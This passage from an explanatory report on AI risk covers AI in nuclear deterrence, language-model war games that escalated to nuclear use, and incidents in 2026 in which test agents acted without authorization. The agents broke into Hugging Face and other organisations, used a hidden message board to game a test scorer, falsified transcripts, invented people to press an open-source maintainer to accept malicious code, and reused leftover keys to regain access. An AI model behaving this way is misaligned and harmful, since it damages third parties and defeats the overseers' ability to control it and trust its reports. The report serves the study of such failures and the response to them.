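AI could make war more likely even if no country uses it in nuclear command, as in the earlier example of a country that uses it to track a rival's missile submarines. Some countries also hide missiles on trucks, and AI could help an enemy find them by combining satellite images with other data.

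Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99.5% | 78% |

An attacker needs to be almost perfect, but near that level a small improvement greatly raises its chance of destroying every launcher. Even with a 98 per cent chance of destroying each one, at least one would probably survive, and few leaders would risk losing a city at those odds. In practice, the launchers' chances of survival are also linked, since one new hiding method could protect them all.

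A country's fear that its nuclear weapons could be destroyed may be more dangerous than an attacker's confidence that it could destroy them. Russia and China have long worried about a "splendid strike", in which the United States destroys most of their nuclear weapons and uses missile defences to stop the rest. They cannot inspect American software, so they have to guess how well it works. Garcia argues that such secrecy encourages each side to assume the worst. A country that thinks its weapons are vulnerable might build more of them, keep them on higher alert or fire early in a crisis.

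Some specialists at the 2025 workshop thought China might be enlarging its arsenal because it worries about the arsenal's survival. They also noted that China could use AI to predict where American sensors will look and move its launchers out of the way. AI therefore helps both the side hiding launchers and the side searching for them, and outsiders can't easily tell which will gain more.

### Language models as wartime leaders

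Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders in a crisis. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that several now-obsolete models tended to escalate simplified conflicts, in rare cases to nuclear use. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer and more detailed games with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

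Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 war games between AI models. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The models led two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One superpower had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Any move at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally turning into a more severe one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

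Payne counted tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows how often each model reached a given level in its 14 appearances, counting its game against itself as two.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Threat of all-out attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
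| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column represent three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level and the accident rule raised that to all-out war.

The 95 per cent figure may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Payne counted every move at or above "Limited Nuclear Use" on his scale, and two of the higher options are threats to attack cities, so a model that only made such a threat would still have passed the threshold.

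### How the models reasoned

The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it about reputation and resolve. They mostly treated nuclear weapons as bargaining tools. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but at the nuclear level it often went further than it had announced. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait". Threats seldom worked, and the opponent backed down after only a quarter of moves at the nuclear level.

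GPT-5.2's behavior varied most with the circumstances. It reached tactical nuclear use in only one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight with one. In one of the games with a deadline, it had shown restraint for most of the game, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which an accident then escalated into all-out war.

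No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

Payne suggests that the models lack the fear that restrained leaders such as Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. They may also have learned from Cold War writings that treat small nuclear weapons as usable. Or human restraint may be weaker than it looks and may not yet have faced enough pressure to fail. The games don't show which explanation is right, and no people played them for comparison. According to Payne, an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues found language models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

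### What such games can show

The rules of Payne's games favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline. Payne takes this as evidence that opponents exploit restraint, but under these rules a restrained player would have lost territory to a more aggressive opponent even if that opponent was not trying to exploit its restraint. The models did not see the numerical scale, but they could see who was gaining territory.

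The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, each leader was told that the side striking first would probably survive and that the one that hesitated faced "total annihilation", which would give anyone who believed it a strong reason to attack. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways from those without, so Payne cannot be sure that time pressure alone changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Accidents affected 86 per cent of the games, but this high rate also follows from the design. If each nuclear-level move has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident, 20 such moves would produce at least one accident 88 per cent of the time.

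The games therefore cannot show how often a language model would use nuclear weapons if a government put it in charge, which Payne says nobody proposes. They are better evidence that a model's behaviour in one type of crisis does not reliably predict its behaviour in another. An official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games might have concluded that it was too cautious. The models Payne tested are already out of date, but tests of any successor would have the same problem.

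A model could also influence a nuclear decision long before a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo lists training, simulation and war gaming as areas where armed forces might adopt language models fairly soon. If planners used games like these to predict how a rival would respond, they might conclude that the rival would never back down, and prepare to strike early. A person would still make the final decision, but would base it on a mistaken forecast. Payne sees such simulations as a useful research tool, provided researchers first check them against how people behave.

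### Where AI could reduce the danger

The strongest case for AI in nuclear forces is for routine work. In 2007 the US Air Force made serious errors handling nuclear weapons and components, and Long thinks AI could help prevent similar ones by tracking parts and maintenance. He also argues that better analysis of satellite images reduces mistakes such as the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. AI could also find flaws in military software before an enemy does, or help inspectors check that a country is keeping to an arms agreement.

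More reliable communications would give a government less reason to act in haste or to build a system like Perimetr, because it could expect its orders to get through after an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* adds that better detection could strengthen deterrence if governments manage problems such as false outputs and software flaws. In 2024, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp also saw both opportunities and risks for AI in the nuclear chain of command, and they revisit this argument in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

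The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) describes the risks and benefits as heavily interconnected, because the same feature can help or harm depending on its use. Speed is useful for finding a worn-out part, when engineers have days to check the result, but much more dangerous when the result is a recommendation to launch. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report therefore proposes requiring new tests and new approval before a tool introduced for support work is used for a more sensitive task.

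None of these analyses estimates how much AI would change the yearly chance of nuclear war. Maintenance and communications look like good places to begin using AI because people can check the output and an error would not necessarily start a war. Evidence for using AI in early warning would have to cover how often the system is right and how officers respond to it under pressure.

### Commitments to human control

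In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) cites this as a sign of growing international agreement. Britain and France have made similar commitments. According to the Federation's 2025 memo, Russia had not joined these initiatives, but there were indications that Russian officials held similar views.

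The US Congress stated in its defence act for the 2025 financial year that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. American officers say much the same in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, but they allow for a person to be either "in" or "on" the loop. Someone in the loop has to approve an action, whereas someone on the loop supervises and can step in. If a system acts within seconds, the supervisor may not have time to stop it.

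According to Garcia, 164 states voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In November 2024, shortly before Biden and Xi met, states voted 165 to 2 for a resolution on military AI in general. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command. More than 100 states supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states. Separate talks in Geneva could produce a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they require consensus and have stalled over definitions.

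The existing promises rule out letting a machine launch missiles on its own authority, which few governments seem to want to do. Long calls agreement on this the "lowest-hanging fruit". The promises barely cover the use of AI for warning and advice. A president who approved a strike within minutes, based on an AI warning and an AI recommendation, would probably not have broken these promises.

Some states may also see an advantage in giving up human control. Experiments Payne cites suggest that a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system backs it, because nobody can lose their nerve. A government might therefore claim to have automated its response even if it had not. Its enemies would have trouble checking, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether a person or a program will decide to fire.

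## Tests and incidents in which AI agents acted without authorization

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers without being told to. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon reported cases of their own. Nobody directed these attacks, unlike the espionage and theft described earlier, so they bear on the theoretical argument that a capable system may pursue its goal in ways its developers never intended. How serious they were depends partly on what counts as losing control.

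### Degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, set out a scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They rate an event by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). After placing 12 scenarios from the literature on these two axes, they distinguished three degrees:

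- *Deviation*: some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily
- *Bounded loss of control*: great damage or suffering that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost
- *Strict loss of control*: permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction

Stix and colleagues class an event as more than a deviation once its economic damage reaches roughly the level that American agencies use to identify national-level events. They stress that the boundaries in their scale are not exact, and they left human disempowerment out of it because it is so uncertain.

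Other definitions would classify the same event differently. The strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* excludes deviations because it requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The definition in a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. All the incidents of July 2026 would meet the bill's definition, but probably none would meet the report's. Stix and colleagues worry that without an agreed definition, false alarms over minor events will lead the public to stop taking the danger seriously.

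### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data, during a test called ExploitGym. The test measures how well a model can break into software. In each task, the agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the filters it uses in its public products. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

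ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation, but some found they could leave each other messages in an internal store of software. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Some assigned work to others. The agents reached the internet, found exposed Hugging Face credentials, and got into the company's servers on 11 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack, a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started, but few of those that knew about it stayed out. More than 90 per cent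 of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

Hugging Face's monitoring software flagged the intrusion. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. After reporting the attack to law enforcement, it announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

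OpenAI did not find evidence of its own role until 20 July. The day before, agents had gained administrator-level control of part of its research infrastructure and set off an alarm. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained internal credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also altered one private collection and proposed a change to it, but the proposed change was never released. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and data. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials.

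On Apollo's scale the attack was probably a deviation, because the known damage fell far short of a national emergency. But it was more persistent than that word suggests. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later, the agents overloaded the software store and it went down. OpenAI replaced it, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before agents set up the new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

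### Why the agents attacked

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Early coverage, including Fortune (2026), had described the agents as looking for answers to the test.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they hardly needed the answers. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They broke into another company largely because of this belief, which was wrong. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag.

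The agents that joined the attack recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the whole group and because they tended to help other agents. One agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, which may partly explain why so many joined.

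This behaviour partly fits the argument from instrumental goals. Credentials, computing power and information are useful for almost any purpose, and the agents gathered all three to pass a test. But they did not consistently try to keep running. Some ended their own runs, or risked failing their tasks, to give the others information about the scorer. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents noted that their credentials had stopped working and decided to wait. A supporter of the argument could reply that it predicts resistance to shutdown only when shutdown would interfere with the goal, and that an agent that ended its run to help the group was still serving the group's goal.

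The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined, but all of them were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, wrote in a summary of the investigation that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst examples, an agent proposed malicious code under a misleading description.

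The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the published version, though METR states that any important omissions are marked in the text.

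### Cases at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model reached the internet, leading to unauthorized access to the systems of three real organisations, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. The earliest incident was in April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

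The Mexico Business News article *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation. Anthropic had run them without its usual filters and monitoring. It stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July and notified the organisations four days later.

AISI gave seven models a security challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs with access to the open internet and the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts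 to make them look harmless.

Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, taking both of its unauthorized actions in that run. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs were not independent; one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, after the activity had been going on for three days, and contained it within about an hour. It found no resulting harm in the real world.

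| Who ran the tests | When agents acted | How people found out | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May to July 2026; Hugging Face attack 10 to 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring, then OpenAI's own alarm on 19 July | Theft of data, credentials and code; repairs |
| Anthropic | From April 2026 | Review of old transcripts in July | Unauthorized access to three organisations |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July 2026 | Alarm about unusual network traffic | None found |

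Hugging Face discovered the attack on its servers before OpenAI did, and Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Other developers may therefore have had similar incidents without noticing.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a stunt to show off how powerful the models were. That is hard to believe of the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had gone to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. It is also hard to believe of AISI's report, because AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and the report embarrasses AISI as well as the developers.

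### Tests of unauthorized behaviour

Researchers can measure how common such behaviour is with tests, which incidents alone cannot show. Shortly before its own incident, AISI reported that every model it had tested on cybersecurity sometimes cheated, meaning it took a forbidden or out-of-scope action to complete its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit to cheating.

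Developers can train models to behave better, but the evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI has done so with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used the Hugging Face attack as the basis for a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when they face difficult or impossible tasks. Without the safeguards used in public products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

Astra behaved worse in independent evaluations, where it attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI described these findings in its more detailed safety documentation but left them out of its launch announcement. Both sets of results could be accurate, because a model may behave differently in different situations, so OpenAI's result of zero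 is weak evidence about how Astra would behave in conditions unlike those of its test.

### Early stages or ordinary security failures

One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last such warning. People who take this view can point out that hundreds of agents worked together on a crime that nobody had ordered, for a test score, and got past the defences of two technology companies. The harm may have stayed small mainly because passing a test requires little power over the world. More capable agents with a larger goal could do much more damage in the same way.

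Others can reasonably see these incidents as security failures in badly configured tests. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and a shared software store that let them communicate. AISI gave its agents internet access and named several systems as out of scope, but OpenAI notes that nobody told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. All three organisations had switched off filters that customers' systems normally have. On this view, the remedy is better network security and clearer instructions, and the incidents provide little evidence about a future takeover.

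Statements about the agents' intentions don't help to decide between these views, because the theoretical argument doesn't assume malice. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but the same is true of the coffee robot in Russell's example.

The two views also overlap, because an incident can be an ordinary organisational failure and still involve an AI system that pursues the wrong goal. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety engineering method that treats any accident as a loss of control, in which a system leaves the limits that keep it safe. This can happen even when every part works as designed, so the paper looks for causes in the whole arrangement of people and machines. Here, that includes the staff who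 received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

Repeating the tests with the faults corrected would give better evidence. If agents stopped breaking the rules once they had solvable tasks and clear limits, the incidents would look like configuration errors. Some of AISI's evidence counts against that explanation. Some of its agents wrongly believed that no permitted solution existed, but in other runs an agent had the information it needed to solve the task properly and still acted without authorization. Researchers would still have to repeat those runs with explicit rules about the internet.

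It also matters whether the agents knew their targets were real. Anthropic's models apparently did not, so their behaviour may be better evidence of confusion than of willingness to harm anyone. The evidence in AISI's analysis was mixed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are the most worrying in this respect, because they recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued.

A third test is whether agents hide their actions from human overseers or resist shutdown, which ordinary configuration errors would not explain well. METR found little sign of this in July. It did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or how training had produced their behaviour, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine these questions after such incidents. The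 answers would also show whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause or only block the particular route the agents took.

The incidents so far are good evidence that AI agents sometimes commit serious violations to complete trivial tasks, and that they can organise themselves to do so. They provide much less evidence that agents make long-term plans to gain power.

### Emergency preparedness and response

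People can prepare for further incidents without settling that dispute. Stix and colleagues expect that some systems would malfunction even if developers could give every system the right goals. They therefore recommend limiting what a system can reach and what it may do, and taking particular care where failures could spread to critical services. AISI has since decided that its staff must justify giving an agent internet access instead of granting it by default.

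In 2025, RAND researchers published several studies, summarised by Gruetzemacher, on what to do if such limits fail. Somani and colleagues proposed a framework for emergency preparedness that emphasises readiness within organisations and coordination between them. Boudreaux and colleagues argued that governments urgently need response plans and outlined the institutions required. Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's extinction study, assessed ways to stop an AI system that had spread around the world. The options included using specialised AI against it, shutting down the internet, and setting off a nuclear explosion high above the Earth to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The last two would do great damage themselves, so they make sense only against a greater danger.

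In his 2026 plan, Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In accidental cases, such as automated systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, the danger ends when someone breaks the connection. For these he recommends automatic, easily reset circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. In adversarial cases, the AI system works against the response and adapts to it. Authorities would then have to escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone.

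| Severity | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolation, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks | Network shutdowns, cutting off computing power, international response |
| Class 2 | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

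The Hugging Face attack would have been hard to classify. It resembled an accident because nobody planned the agents' cooperation, but the agents also looked for ways round each obstacle, as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher allows for such overlaps. A simple circuit-breaker that stopped the test at any unapproved internet connection might have been enough to halt the agents before they reached Hugging Face. False alarms would have done little harm, since OpenAI could have restarted the test. Automatic responses are harder to justify at the higher levels, where a false alarm could shut down a country's networks.

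Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing a system from eliminating the threat, because a contained system may start again when people relax their controls. Something similar happened on a small scale on 19 July, after the first agents had been stopped. Agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

A response plan would be useless in scenarios where people could never regain control, so Gruetzemacher recommends making those scenarios less likely in advance, for example with physical shut-off switches under human control. He builds on work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who propose security based on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not overcome. The superintelligence would then have to rely more on methods that might fail or expose it, such as persuading people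 to help.

His plan does not cover how to detect or verify a loss of control, which proved difficult in 2026. Hugging Face's staff contained the intrusion without knowing whether they faced criminals using AI or agents acting on their own. When they tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters blocked their requests for containing real attack code. They finished the analysis with an open-weight Chinese model on their own computers, and Hugging Face now advises other companies to have a capable model ready before they need one.
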